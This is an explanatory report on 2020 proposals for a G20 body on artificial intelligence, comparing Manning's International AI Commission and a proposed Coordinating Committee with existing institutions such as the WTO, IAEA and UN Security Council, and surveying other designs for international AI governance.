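# Proposals for a G20 commission on artificial intelligence, and how earlier international bodies for new technologies have fared

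## What the G20 is and what an international body can do

The Group of Twenty (G20) is a forum in which 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union discuss economic policy. Two proposals for a permanent G20 body on artificial intelligence (AI) appeared in 2020. Robert Manning, an American foreign-policy analyst, wanted an International AI Commission to define core principles and monitor a regulatory regime. Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach, in *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a committee to coordinate the many organisations already working on AI. The G20 has set up neither. It has no treaty behind it, no staff of its own and no power to bind its members, and these limits partly determine whether it could create such a body and whether the body would change anything.

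### How the G20 works

Finance ministers and central bank governors began to meet as the G20 in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis. Heads of government joined them in 2008, during a much larger crisis. Of the 19 member countries, five are in the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Argentina), five are in Europe (Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Russia), and seven are in Asia and the Middle East (China, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Türkiye and Saudi Arabia). The other two are South Africa and Australia. According to the G20's website, its members produce about 85% of the world's output and have about two-thirds of its people.

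One country holds the presidency each year. It hosts the summit, chairs the meetings and sets the agenda in consultation with the other members. The 19 member countries are divided into five groups of at most four, and the presidency passes to a different group each year. The two regional unions do not hold the presidency. To provide some continuity, the previous, current and next presidents work together as a "troika".

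The G20's work runs along two tracks. Finance ministers and central bankers lead one. The leaders' personal envoys, known as "sherpas", lead the other and negotiate through the year on everything else, from agriculture to the digital economy. Each track has working groups of officials, and by 2025 there were more than 20. The United States took the presidency in December 2025 and built its year around four groups, one of them on technological innovation, according to the Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump*.

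A summit normally produces a leaders' declaration, which the members adopt together. If they cannot agree, the host can issue a chair's statement instead, which only describes what the members did and did not agree on, according to the research institute ISS Africa. The finance ministers' meeting of September 2026 produced only a chair's statement, which included China's objections to several paragraphs.

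The G20 decides by consensus, without voting. Gu (2025), in *What the G20 Summit Declaration Means*, gives the traditional rule as no objection from any member in attendance. The Johannesburg summit of November 2025 tested this rule. The United States boycotted the meeting and opposed any declaration in its absence. South Africa, the host, went ahead with a declaration and called the result "sufficient consensus". Reuters' *G20 declaration in defiance of US marks rare victory for multilateralism* (2025) reports that every member except the United States and Argentina supported it. Argentina's Foreign Ministry, in *The Argentine Republic did not join the final document* (2025), called it a breach of the rules, which in its reading require the consensus of all members. The two readings differ on whether an absent member can block a text, and the G20 has no charter that settles the question.

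Without a charter, G20 members also have no guaranteed place at meetings. The United States did not invite South Africa to the 2026 meetings, although South Africa is a founding member and says it still belongs. Poland, which wants to join, attended the foreign ministers' meeting as a guest. *Who Gets a Seat at the G20?* (Sunny, 2026) points out that the host controls the invitations and that an invitation does not make a guest a permanent member. An AI body that drew its membership from the G20 would need its own rule on who may attend, or a single presidency could shut a member out for a year.

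For the *G20@20 Review* (2025) of South Africa's G20 Presidency, officials surveyed the members on the forum's first full cycle of presidencies, and 20 of the 21 replied. The members still wanted to keep the G20 informal, which the review defines as having no charter, treaty or permanent secretariat. Three-quarters of them also thought that it had become less effective over time, and they blamed geopolitical tension, an agenda that had grown too large and poor continuity between presidencies. A standing body, meaning one with its own staff and a mandate that continues between meetings, would help with continuity but do nothing about geopolitical tension. To create one, the members would have to give up some of the G20's informality.

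### How the G20 can bring a body into being

Because the G20 has no staff of its own, the simplest way for it to get work done is to give the job to an existing organisation. When it wanted to stop multinational firms from shifting profits into tax havens, it turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a treaty organisation of mostly rich countries with a large economic staff. G20 leaders endorsed a 15-point action plan in 2015, and the G20 and OECD then opened an "Inclusive Framework" in which more than 140 countries and territories now take part. Opening the work to non-members mattered because neither China nor India belongs to the OECD. Using an existing organisation is quick and cheap, but it means working with that organisation's members and established practices.

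The G20 can also create new bodies. In 2009 it created the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators. Smaller bodies usually rely on a host organization. After a run of food price spikes, G20 agriculture ministers launched the Agricultural Market Information System in 2011 to pool data on crops and stocks, and its secretariat sits in the United Nations' food agency in Rome. The World Bank hosts the Pandemic Fund, which the G20 helped to launch in 2022. The host supplies what the G20 lacks, such as employment contracts, a bank account and a legal identity. Jelinek and colleagues went further and called for a permanent AI committee with a charter, though they conceded that it would need the members' consensus and additional money.

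The slowest way is a treaty. The G20 cannot conclude one itself, but its members can agree to open talks or help advance talks already under way elsewhere. Each state then decides whether to sign and ratify. The German G20 Presidency's *Group of Twenty*, a question-and-answer page, credits G20 resolutions with "key impetus" for binding agreements at the United Nations and cites the 2015 Paris climate agreement as the latest example. As a past host, Germany has an interest in emphasizing the G20's role. The United Nations had already opened the Paris negotiations in 2011, and it is hard to know how much the G20 added.

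### Treaty organisations, forums and private bodies

These routes lead to different kinds of body. A treaty organisation, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), is based on a text that its member states have ratified. The IAEA has a statute, a budget to which members must contribute, and inspectors. A treaty organisation can have any powers its treaty grants, and it keeps them when the host or the political mood changes. Creating one takes years of negotiation, followed by domestic ratification, which in some countries requires a vote that the government may lose.

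In an informal intergovernmental forum, such as the G20, governments meet regularly without any such text. *What Does the G20 Do?*, a guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, notes that G20 agreements lack the force of international law and depend on each state's political will to carry them out. But such a forum can act quickly. In 2008 and 2009, G20 members agreed on spending measures worth $4 trillion, which no treaty conference could have done in that time.

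Private and mixed bodies can exist without an agreement among governments. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's system of addresses, is a non-profit company under Californian law. It works through contracts with the firms that run the address registries, and governments advise it. Such a body can move as fast as its participants like and can bind those who sign contracts with it, but it has no authority over states.

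### What a body can do, and what states must agree to

The functions of international bodies can be ranked by how far they reach into a country's own affairs. Stating principles ranks lowest. Most of what governments have agreed on AI is of this kind, including the G20 AI Principles of 2019. Lawyers call such texts soft law, meaning agreed principles, standards or guidelines that create no legal obligation. A government consents by not objecting to the wording. Radu (2024), in *The G20 and Global AI Governance*, places soft law and treaties at opposite ends of a spectrum, and observes that soft instruments take less time to negotiate and are open to companies and technical bodies as well as to states.

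Setting standards requires more precision than agreeing on principles. To turn the principle that banks should be sound into a standard, a body has to specify how much capital a bank must hold against its loans, so that an outsider can tell whether the bank complies. The Basel III rules on bank capital, launched at the G20's Seoul summit in 2010, are standards of this type and have no legal force of their own. Officials first agree on the text, and each country then has to write it into its own regulations, but many countries do not take the second step.

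Monitoring means collecting and publishing information on whether members do what they agreed. Governments usually consent to answer questionnaires and to be named in the results. Some monitoring uses public records and needs no consent. For example, a research group at the University of Toronto has for years graded G20 members on whether they keep their promises. Monitoring needs lasting staff and funding, so Radu places monitoring tools halfway along the spectrum, beside specialised bodies and well above declarations. Peer review is a more thorough form of monitoring, in which officials from other members assess one member's rules and practice.

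Verification requires much more of governments, which must let outsiders in to check their reports against independent evidence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, each member declares its relevant chemical sites and admits international inspectors to check them. Another member may also demand a short-notice inspection of any place on its territory. Members have agreed in advance not to refuse these inspections, and only a three-quarters vote of the treaty organisation's executive council can stop one. Companies own many of the plants, so members also had to pass national laws to give the inspectors access. AI would raise the same problem, since private firms own most of the leading models and the data centres that run them.

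A body that settles disputes rules on whether a member has broken its obligations. States may accept such rulings case by case, as they sometimes do at the International Court of Justice, or accept them all in advance, as they do when they join the World Trade Organization (WTO). If neither side appeals, a WTO panel's ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so the loser cannot block it alone. A state that has consented in advance can still obstruct the process later. The United States held up appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, the body had too few members to hear a case.

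The strongest power an international body can have is to penalise states. If a country ignores a WTO ruling, the WTO can authorise the country that won the case to raise tariffs against it. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions that every UN member must apply, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. States accepted this power when they ratified the UN Charter. The G20 has no such power. According to The Conversation, it can neither make binding rules nor act against states that fail to comply. Its members can punish one another separately, through tariffs or export controls, but they do not need a common body for that.

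A body that the G20 created by declaration alone could state principles, set standards, and carry out monitoring and peer reviews. A government might invite inspectors in, but the members would in practice need a treaty for inspections, rulings or penalties that a government could not refuse.

Some useful work does not fit on this ladder. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four tasks for international AI institutions, including two of this kind, assessing the science and sharing the technology's benefits with poorer countries. The other two are setting norms and standards, and collective security. The paper argues that no single institution will do all four, and predicts a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one subject with none of them in charge. Climate policy already looks like this, with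 a UN convention, a scientific panel, several funds, the development banks, networks of cities and the G20 all involved. The arrangement lets a few willing countries proceed without waiting for everyone. It also leaves gaps, duplicates effort, and allows a government that dislikes one body's answer to take the question to another.

### Output, compliance and effect

People who call an international body a success may be referring to its output, compliance or effect. Output is the declarations, standards, reports and grants that the body produces, and it is the easiest of the three to count. Compliance is conduct that matches a commitment, whether or not the commitment caused it. Effect is the change in conduct or harm that would not have happened without the body or agreement.

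Members of an international body can adopt a recommendation and then fail to carry it out. In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. By mid-2024, Radu reports, less than a quarter of them had put its policy tools into practice. Effects are even harder to see than compliance, and opinions are weak evidence of them. Eighty per cent of G20 members told South Africa's G20 Presidency that the forum had been very or somewhat effective in dealing with financial and economic challenges, but they were assessing a forum they take part in.

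Countries can comply fully with an agreement that has no effect. Suppose ten countries promise that developers on their soil will test at least 80% of new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, to see whether they could help someone make biological weapons. Developers in all ten countries already test 90% because their insurers insist on it, and a year later they still test 90%. Every country has complied, but the promise has not changed the testing rate.

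Suppose the same ten countries had instead made a harder promise, that outside laboratories would test every new model. Before the agreement, outside laboratories tested 20% of new models. A year later they test 60% in each country, and without the agreement they would have tested 30%. A table of compliance would show a total failure because no country tests every model, even though the agreement raised outside testing 30 percentage points above what it would otherwise have been.

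Consensus tends to favour promises that are easy to keep, since a government that can block any text has little reason to accept a demanding one. Even an easy promise may do some good later. If competition tempted developers to drop their tests, and the promise kept 90% of them testing when only 50% would otherwise have continued, the agreement would have an effect of 40 percentage points although nothing had visibly changed. But nobody can observe how many would have continued without the agreement. Researchers who study treaties statistically have to estimate such figures, often from the behaviour of states that did not join, and those states may have stayed out because they never intended to act as the members do.

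## The two G20 proposals of 2020

Manning, in one proposal, and Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach, in the other, started from the complaint that governments had agreed on broad principles for AI, in the G20 and elsewhere, but had no means of putting them into practice.

### Manning's versions of a commission

Manning set out the idea in several short texts for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, but the texts do not all describe the same institution. In the shortest, Manning called on the United States, China, the European Union and Japan to lead a G20 effort to create an international commission. The commission would define core principles, such as doing no harm to humans, and "oversee and monitor an AI regulatory regime". Manning gave it only the principles to define, so somebody else would presumably write the regime's rules.

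The Atlantic Council's *Artificial intelligence principles* (2020), a longer article published in June, ends with four recommendations. Manning first called for a presidential commission to work out American policy on data and AI, which he thought indispensable for American leadership. He then proposed a G20 mandate to negotiate norms, standards and principles, along with a new international mechanism "to codify and monitor them". He also wanted talks on AI governance between the United States, the EU and China, this time without Japan.

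The fourth recommendation was the International AI Commission (IAIC), a standing regulatory body under the United Nations with a mandate from the Security Council. It would set standards, as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) does for telecommunications, and arbitrate disputes, as the WTO does. Engineers, technologists, technology firms and legal experts would sit on an advisory board.

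Manning did not explain whether the G20's monitoring mechanism would develop into the IAIC or exist beside it. His chapter on AI in a longer paper of July 2020, also for the Atlantic Council, suggests a route that needs no new body. The G20 would reach consensus on principles, and governments would then write them into a Security Council resolution or take them to an existing organisation such as the ITU, the WTO or the World Bank.

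How much governments would have to give up depends on the version chosen. A G20 declaration could set up a commission that monitors principles, but not a regulator that issues binding rulings. The IAIC would therefore be a UN body, and the G20 would at most do preparatory work for it.

Later advocates have asked for less than an international commission. *AI Unleashed* (2023), from the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, repeats the June list of principles almost word for word, but it only calls on the G7 or the G20 to build consensus on regulation and on scientists to meet under UN auspices.

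### The case that rivals already agree

Manning's plan depends on a claim that the leading powers had already accepted the same principles. He compared four documents and drew five common principles from them:

- Human agency and benefit: AI should add to human well-being, and people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to it.
- Safety and responsibility: systems should meet agreed standards, resist attack and be verifiably safe.
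- Transparency in failure: when a system malfunctions or does harm, someone should be able to explain how and why it made its decision.
- Avoiding arms races: states should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and humans should make any decision to use lethal force.
- Periodic review: governments and experts should revisit the principles as the technology develops.

The July chapter adds a sixth, people's right to see and control the data they generate.

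The four documents are the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers drew up in California in 2017, a 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards, and two 2019 texts, one by a European Commission expert group and one by the OECD. They overlap on safety, accountability and transparency. The white paper calls for "universal regulatory principles", and its demand for an explanation of how and why an AI system makes a decision is close to Manning's third principle.

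The documents are weaker evidence of what governments would accept. Manning conceded in the chapter for the Atlantic Council that the Asilomar principles are nongovernmental and that the other three are "less-than-firm commitments" by individual states. A standards institute issued the Chinese paper, which he called semi-official. The AI principles that the G20 adopted in June 2019 would have been stronger evidence, because both the American and Chinese governments endorsed them. Manning mentioned them mainly as a copy of the OECD's principles.

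Autonomous weapons are also a far less common concern than the other items on the list. In Manning's own summaries of the four documents, only the Asilomar principles touch on them. He acknowledged in July that no major power had endorsed a ban on such weapons, and that UN talks since 2014 had failed even to define them. One reason is that a supervised weapon and an autonomous one may differ only in their software, which an inspector cannot see from outside.

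Manning cited 5G as proof that rivals can still cooperate. American and Chinese firms competed fiercely over mobile networks but agreed on the technical standards because they all wanted to sell to a global market. The comparison works for some AI standards, such as file formats, but less well for safety rules. A phone maker loses by ignoring the 5G standard, because its phones cannot connect to the network, whereas an AI developer that skips an expensive safety test may reach the market first.

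More recent evidence has the same limits. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) covers 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and finds no language of race or rivalry in their passages on AI governance. But every member can object to the wording of such documents, and few governments would let a text describe them as racing. In the June article for the Atlantic Council, Manning proposed a better test, urging the United States, the EU and Japan to open negotiations on binding agreements to find out whether China was sincere. Negotiators would soon learn how much of the agreement was real as they turned each principle into an obligation.

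### Agreement after a catastrophe

Manning (2020) argued in *II. The governance conundrum* that nations often agree to ban the use of a technology only after catastrophic results, citing poison gas in the First World War and the atomic bomb in the Second. His companion chapter on AI added the example of the arms-control agreements that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He thought governments might not take governing AI seriously until there was a similar crisis or an actual war.

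Some of Manning's examples fit the claim better than others. Governments banned the use of poison gas in 1925, seven years after the war, but a treaty with inspectors came into force only in 1997. The states that have nuclear weapons have never agreed to ban their use, and he described a taboo in that case. His survey also includes the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit before anyone had used one there.

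Manning's second explanation does not require a disaster. He wrote that norms against a weapon work best when governments feel that their own vulnerability outweighs any advantage from using it. A catastrophe can create this feeling, but a near miss or convincing test results might too. He thought that AI should "in theory" be a case of mutual vulnerability, since AI accidents could hurt any country. If he was right about the timing, though, the G20 would be unlikely to create a strong commission before a crisis, and a plan drafted in advance would mainly provide a text to use when one came.

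### The Coordinating Committee

Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach wrote for the Think 20, a network of research institutes that advises the G20, during Saudi Arabia's presidency. Jelinek worked at the Taihe Institute, a Chinese think tank, Kerimi at the World Economic Forum and Wallach at Yale. They argued that AI was hard to govern because it is many technologies with different risks in each sector, because countries compete fiercely to lead in it, and because countries with different political systems want different things from it. National and regional rules had multiplied in response. The three saw benefits in this, because local regulators notice problems early and can fit solutions to local needs, but they feared that governments keen on "digital sovereignty" would let these rules diverge until none of them worked well.

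One of the 2020 proposals was for a G20 Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence, described as a "metagovernor", a body that coordinates other governing bodies. The first of its four institutional features would be comprehensive coordination. The committee would link the G20's own working groups and advisory networks with outside organisations and divide tasks among them. The second would be accountable procedures, with published rules on how members reach decisions and how they proceed when they cannot agree.

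The third feature, strategic foresight, comes closest to monitoring. Staff would follow AI and AI policy around the world, keep an updated list of threats, issue early warnings and point out where existing rules conflict or leave gaps. The last feature is public consultation. A separate secretariat would let civil society groups and countries outside the G20 take part in official policy discussions.

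The proposed structure is large for a forum that has no staff. A permanent committee of heads of government and "key non-state representatives" would sit at the top, with a charter and two or more co-chairs who would change every year. Below it, the brief lists an advisory group, a working group, a "cooperation accelerator", a "policy incubator" and an observatory with a help desk. Jelinek and colleagues said little about what the accelerator and the incubator would do from day to day.

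They proposed seven themes for the agenda:

1. Digital sovereignty, and how to reconcile it with open trade and cooperation.
2. An inclusive digital economy, including a fair transition for workers.
3. Imbalances of market power, and the needs of developing countries.
4. International security, especially the spread of offensive cyber tools.
5. System failures and the exploitation of engineering flaws.
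6. AI for the common good, in fields such as health, energy and food.
7. The coordination machinery itself, which members would keep under review.

The G20 does not normally deal with security, but the three authors wanted an exception for AI. The list is so broad that it could repeat a weakness of the G20 as a whole. Members surveyed for South Africa's 2025 review blamed the forum's decline on an agenda that had grown too large.

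Jelinek and colleagues ruled out enforcement, arguing that a single legal structure with direct powers over states would be "neither feasible nor desirable". Members would seek consensus, make recommendations and agree on plans, and other organisations would carry out much of the work. The committee would not issue new governance instruments of its own, but it could help prepare and negotiate treaties. The brief calls for "sanctionable" procedures but does not specify who could impose a sanction or for what.

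Even this would need every member's agreement and new money, so the authors suggested a lighter first step, a Coordinating Forum for the Governance of AI, which the G20 could hold without reforming anything. Governments and other major players would attend voluntarily but regularly, discuss what a permanent committee should look like, and follow up with joint declarations and tasks. The authors expected the forum to lead to the committee, but they set no deadline or condition for the change, so it could meet for years without doing so.

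Jelinek and colleagues acknowledged several obstacles. Great-power rivalry, nationalism and populism would make governments afraid of losing influence to the committee, and the G20 resists reforming itself. Large businesses might also resist, because they have informal access to G20 governments and would lose some of that privilege if everyone else gained a formal channel. In the committee's favour, Jelinek and colleagues cited the interest of the middle powers, the countries below the first rank that gain most from working through common institutions.

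At the Johannesburg summit of 2025, middle powers secured a declaration without the United States. But a committee on AI without the country where many of the leading developers are based would coordinate only part of the field. The United States made AI a focus of the 2026 summit, which the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* takes as a sign that Washington has not ruled out collaboration. The direction has changed, however. According to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, ministers at a 2026 meeting, including China's, agreed to an approach that avoids creating new regulators.

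### What the designs specify

The table compares the commission in Manning's shortest text, his IAIC and the Coordinating Committee.

| | Manning's G20 commission | IAIC | Coordinating Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Define core principles; oversee and monitor a regulatory regime. Unsaid: who writes the rules | Regulate AI standards and ethics | Coordinate existing bodies; watch for threats and gaps in the rules |
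| **Membership** | The US, China, the EU and Japan lead the effort to create it. Unsaid: who else belongs | Unsaid, apart from an advisory board of experts and firms | Heads of government and non-state representatives. Unsaid: who picks the latter |
| **Powers** | Monitoring. Unsaid: what follows a breach | Standards and arbitration. Unsaid: whether rulings bind, and the penalty for ignoring one | Recommendations and plans by consensus; no enforcement |
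| **Seat** | Unsaid | Under the UN. Unsaid: which city | Inside the G20. Unsaid: which city, or which host organisation |
| **Funding** | Unsaid | Unsaid | "Additional resources". Unsaid: how much, and from whom |

The largest gap in all three is funding. A body that tests claims about advanced AI needs computing power and engineers whom private firms pay very well. The next largest gap is membership, because a rule that works among the G20's 21 members may not work among the UN's 193.

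### One dispute in both designs

An invented case shows how the designs would differ in use. Norland and Sudova are members of the G20. A company in Norland sells AI software that balances supply and demand on electricity grids, and Sudova's grid operator buys it. The software shuts down a third of Sudova's power stations, leaving four million people without electricity for two days. Sudova asks for the company's logs and test records to find out why. The company refuses because they contain trade secrets, and Norland's government supports it, although both governments have endorsed transparency in failure.

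Suppose first that the IAIC exists and copies the WTO's procedure. Consultations between Norland and Sudova fail, and Sudova asks for a panel. Under WTO rules, Norland can block the first request but cannot block the second alone. A real dispute between Brazil and the United States had reached this stage in November 2026. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that talks had failed in September, and that the United States then objected to Brazil's first request for a panel.

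Once Sudova has its panel, the result depends on how precise the rules are. The panel's job is easy if the IAIC has already adopted a standard that gives a developer 30 days to hand over its logs after a blackout. If the IAIC has adopted only the principle, the panel must decide which records are covered, who may see them and how to protect trade secrets, and Norland will protest that it never agreed to those terms.

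Suppose the panel nevertheless rules for Sudova and Norland ignores the ruling. The WTO could let Sudova raise tariffs on Norland's goods. That penalty works because WTO members have promised each other low tariffs and can withdraw that promise. Manning did not say what members of the IAIC would promise each other, so it is unclear what Sudova could withhold. Members might have to offer each other something valuable when they join, such as easier access to their markets for AI products.

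The Coordinating Committee has no procedure for complaints. Sudova would report the blackout to the observatory, which could within days warn other countries that run the same software. A working group would compare disclosure laws and might find that Norland's law protects trade secrets even after an accident. The committee would try to agree on a recommendation that all members make an exception for accidents. If Norland prevented a consensus, the members would record their differences and keep talking. Sudova would not get the logs through either the committee or the voluntary forum, and if only the forum existed, Norland could stay away.

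The committee's defenders could answer that a common rule on accident records would cover every later blackout, whereas a ruling would settle the dispute over only one. This is a good answer when countries want the same thing and only need to agree on the details. If they all want a standard form for reporting AI accidents and care little which one, they can agree on it in one meeting, and no country gains by using a different one later.

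A committee without powers works poorly where countries gain by abandoning a shared rule. Suppose two countries would each be $5 billion better off if both required a six-month safety test than if neither did. But a country that drops the test while the other keeps it gains another $10 billion in sales at the other's expense, so each is tempted to drop it. The committee can expose a country that does, but it cannot take away the $10 billion. Jelinek and colleagues named fierce competition as one of the three causes of the problem, and their design has the least effect on that cause.

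### The Security Council's mandate and veto

Manning probably wanted a Security Council mandate because the Council can bind every UN member at once, without ratification. It did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which obliges all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from groups such as terrorists. Manning included the resolution in his survey of existing rules. With a similar resolution, an IAIC would avoid the years of treaty-making that most regulators need.

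A UN Security Council resolution requires nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Moving the project from the G20 to the Council therefore changes who can stop it. Japan and the EU, two of Manning's four leading AI powers, have no veto there, although France, an EU member, does. Russia has a veto but is not one of the four.

After the vote, the veto would matter mainly in enforcement. The commission could adopt standards and hear cases without asking the Council each time. But if Norland were a permanent member and ignored the panel, it could veto sanctions against itself, because the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement but not on sanctions. A permanent member friendly to Norland could also veto the sanctions.

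An expiry date would also endanger the IAIC, because any permanent member of the Council could veto its renewal. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions against North Korea, and the panel closed at the end of April. If the Council created the IAIC without an end date, the body would continue unless the Council voted to abolish it, which any permanent member could veto.

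Manning's best defence of the veto is that an AI commission opposed by the United States or China would have little influence over the most capable models anyway, whatever its legal basis. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach 2025) describes an American administration that is dismissing global governance of AI, but also argues that neither power can fully deal with the risks alone. On this view, the two must first reach an understanding, and the Council's approval would then follow. This defence justifies a veto for the United States and China, but it does not explain why Russia, Britain and France should each have one too.

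Manning thought that for outer space, agreements among the handful of countries active there might be more practical than "a cumbersome UN framework". By his account, the leading AI powers were just as few. But he also noted that much AI research is openly available, so small and medium-sized countries can enter the field far more easily than they could build nuclear weapons. This helps to justify using the UN for AI, because a pact among four powers would leave those countries out.

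### WTO rulings without an appeals court

When Manning proposed WTO-style arbitration in June 2020, the WTO had been unable to hear new appeals for six months, which his article does not mention. Although a single member cannot block a panel's ruling, it can block the appointment of judges to the Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals court. According to JURIST's *US blockage of judges disables World Trade Organization appeals court* (2019), the court normally had seven judges with staggered four-year terms and needed three to hear a case. The United States was therefore able to disable the court by objecting to every appointment as judges' terms expired.

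The empty court also weakened the panels. Members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending, and an appeal to a court without judges stays pending. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States appealed in February 2026 against a ruling on its tax credits. Other governments also block rulings this way. The EU appealed in November 2025 against a ruling that Indonesia had won, according to the Third World Network, a research and advocacy group. Norland could do the same in the dispute over the blackout and keep the logs.

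Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration did not reverse the blockage it inherited and wanted to reconsider appeals as part of a wider reform. In November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies, and the United States refused again. The United States complains that the judges created rights and obligations to which members had never agreed, and it counts 56 examples between 2000 and 2019. Judges at an AI commission would face this charge sooner, because the principles they would apply are much vaguer than trade law.

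The rule on appointments was the part that failed, and governments have since found a way round it, which counts in Manning's favour. A group of WTO members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), which sends appeals between them to arbitrators. Pauwelyn (2023) wrote *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* after its first award. The second, described by the law firm Aceris Law, came in a case about China's enforcement of intellectual property. According to *MPIA Update* (2025), the arrangement had 29 parties by June 2025, counting the EU and its member states as one. The participants choose the arbitrators by consensus, so a country outside the arrangement cannot block appointments.

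China, the EU and Japan take part in the MPIA, so three of Manning's four AI powers have accepted binding appeals in trade disputes. The United States has not. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years and hope that the MPIA will one day cover every WTO member.

The founders of an AI commission could copy this rule or allow no appeals. WTO members discussed the second option in October 2026, when they considered making panel reports final. Neither change would address the American complaint that judges invent obligations, and a government that can no longer block the judges may refuse to join.

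The United States has kept using the rest of the WTO dispute system. According to the US trade office's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), it again opposed appointing new appeals judges at that meeting but supported a decision that preserved two other countries' right to have a panel report adopted under the usual rule. An AI commission with a single panel stage and narrow written rules might therefore have a better chance of American consent than one with an appeals court. The commission would first have to write those rules, because a panel cannot apply "transparency in failure" until someone decides which records a developer must hand over.

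## Designs that place the body outside the G20

Neither of the 2020 designs gave a government much reason to obey a rule it found burdensome. Many others have designed international AI bodies, usually without the G20. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) reviews 49 proposals for new institutions and sorts them into seven models by function. It mentions the G20 Coordinating Committee only as a way of adapting an existing institution.

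| Model | What the body would do | One proposed body |
|---|---|---|
| **Scientific consensus** | Assess the evidence without prescribing policy | Global AI Observatory, with a database of AI incidents and an annual report |
| **Political consensus and norms** | Help governments agree on soft law | Emerging Technology Coalition, a group of democracies |
| **Coordination of regulation** | Align national rules, sometimes by certifying firms or countries | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
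| **Enforcement** | Ban, license, inspect or track dangerous technology | International AI Safety Agency, which would approve large training runs |
| **Emergency response** | Warn of incidents and coordinate the reaction to them | Geotechnology Stability Board |
| **Joint research** | Pool money, computers and researchers | A "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory |
| **Sharing benefits** | Give countries access to technology they lack | Frontier AI Collaborative |

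Proposals for enforcement are especially common, and many copy the IAEA. Few proposals deal with emergencies. The number of proposals reflects interest more than feasibility. Maas and Villalobos warn that designers who copy bodies founded decades ago often underestimate how much has changed since, and that states now tend to extend existing rules and institutions.

### Expert advice and soft law

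*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible institutions. The team included researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One of the proposed institutions, a Commission on Frontier AI, would gather experts to assess the technology's opportunities and risks and tell governments what the experts agree on, much as the IPCC does for climate change. Unlike Manning's commission, it would not monitor any rules. It would have influence only if a shared view of the danger led governments to act.

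Ho and colleagues were unsure that an international expert panel would work. The IPCC's latest assessment had drawn on 14,000 scientific papers, whereas there was little research on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might also push the experts towards their own interests, and a panel with members from every region might agree on less. They thought smaller, less formal panels might keep up better with the technology.

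In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) proposed an organisation that would start with soft law and perhaps gain stronger powers later. They judged how hard a law is by how precise it is, how far it binds, and whether it gives an outside body the authority to interpret and apply it. Soft law falls short on at least one of these.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an informal International Artificial Intelligence Organization in a neutral host country. It would issue non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards before national policies drifted too far apart. They acknowledged that several features of AI call for hard law. Violations are difficult to detect, countries are tempted to cheat because AI may shift the balance of power, and one country's policy affects others. They chose an informal body because governments had not agreed on what to regulate and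 would be reluctant to delegate decisions that touch national security.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith cited as a precedent the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947, which developed into the World Trade Organization nearly half a century later. The GATT bound its members from the start, so it is better evidence that a loose organisation can become a formal one than that non-binding rules can become binding. Erdélyi and Goldsmith conceded that some successful bodies stay informal permanently, and they did not say what would cause an informal body to become formal.

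One proposal rejects the G20 as a home for the work because the group's agenda is much wider than AI, and because the G20 is more valuable as a flexible group that governments can mobilise quickly in support of formal organisations. The proposal would accept doing without a new organisation if an existing one, such as the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, took the lead.

### From self-reporting to inspection

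Ho and colleagues' Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries adopt them and possibly monitor compliance. In the least intrusive form of monitoring, countries would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. The organisation could go further and examine each country's regulations, and sometimes whether officials enforce them. It could also detect and inspect large data centres, much as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites.

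The organisation would rely on exclusion for enforcement. Countries that stayed out could lose access to advanced AI or computing power, or members could refuse to import their AI products. The Frontier AI Collaborative, which would buy or develop advanced systems for countries without them, could offer access as a reward for joining. The remaining institution, an AI Safety Project, would do research and have no regulatory role.

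Ho and colleagues also saw speed as a problem, because international standards take a long time to write and a frontier model is outdated and widely available within a year. A club of like-minded states could move faster but might find it harder to enlist other countries later.

Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, originally proposed something closer to the IAEA. As Maas and Villalobos describe it, Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency would have drawn its main red line at weapons that act without meaningful human control and at systems that people might not be able to control or contain. It would have set safety standards, traced those responsible for "rogue" AI, given early notice of emergencies, and enforced its rules in graduated steps.

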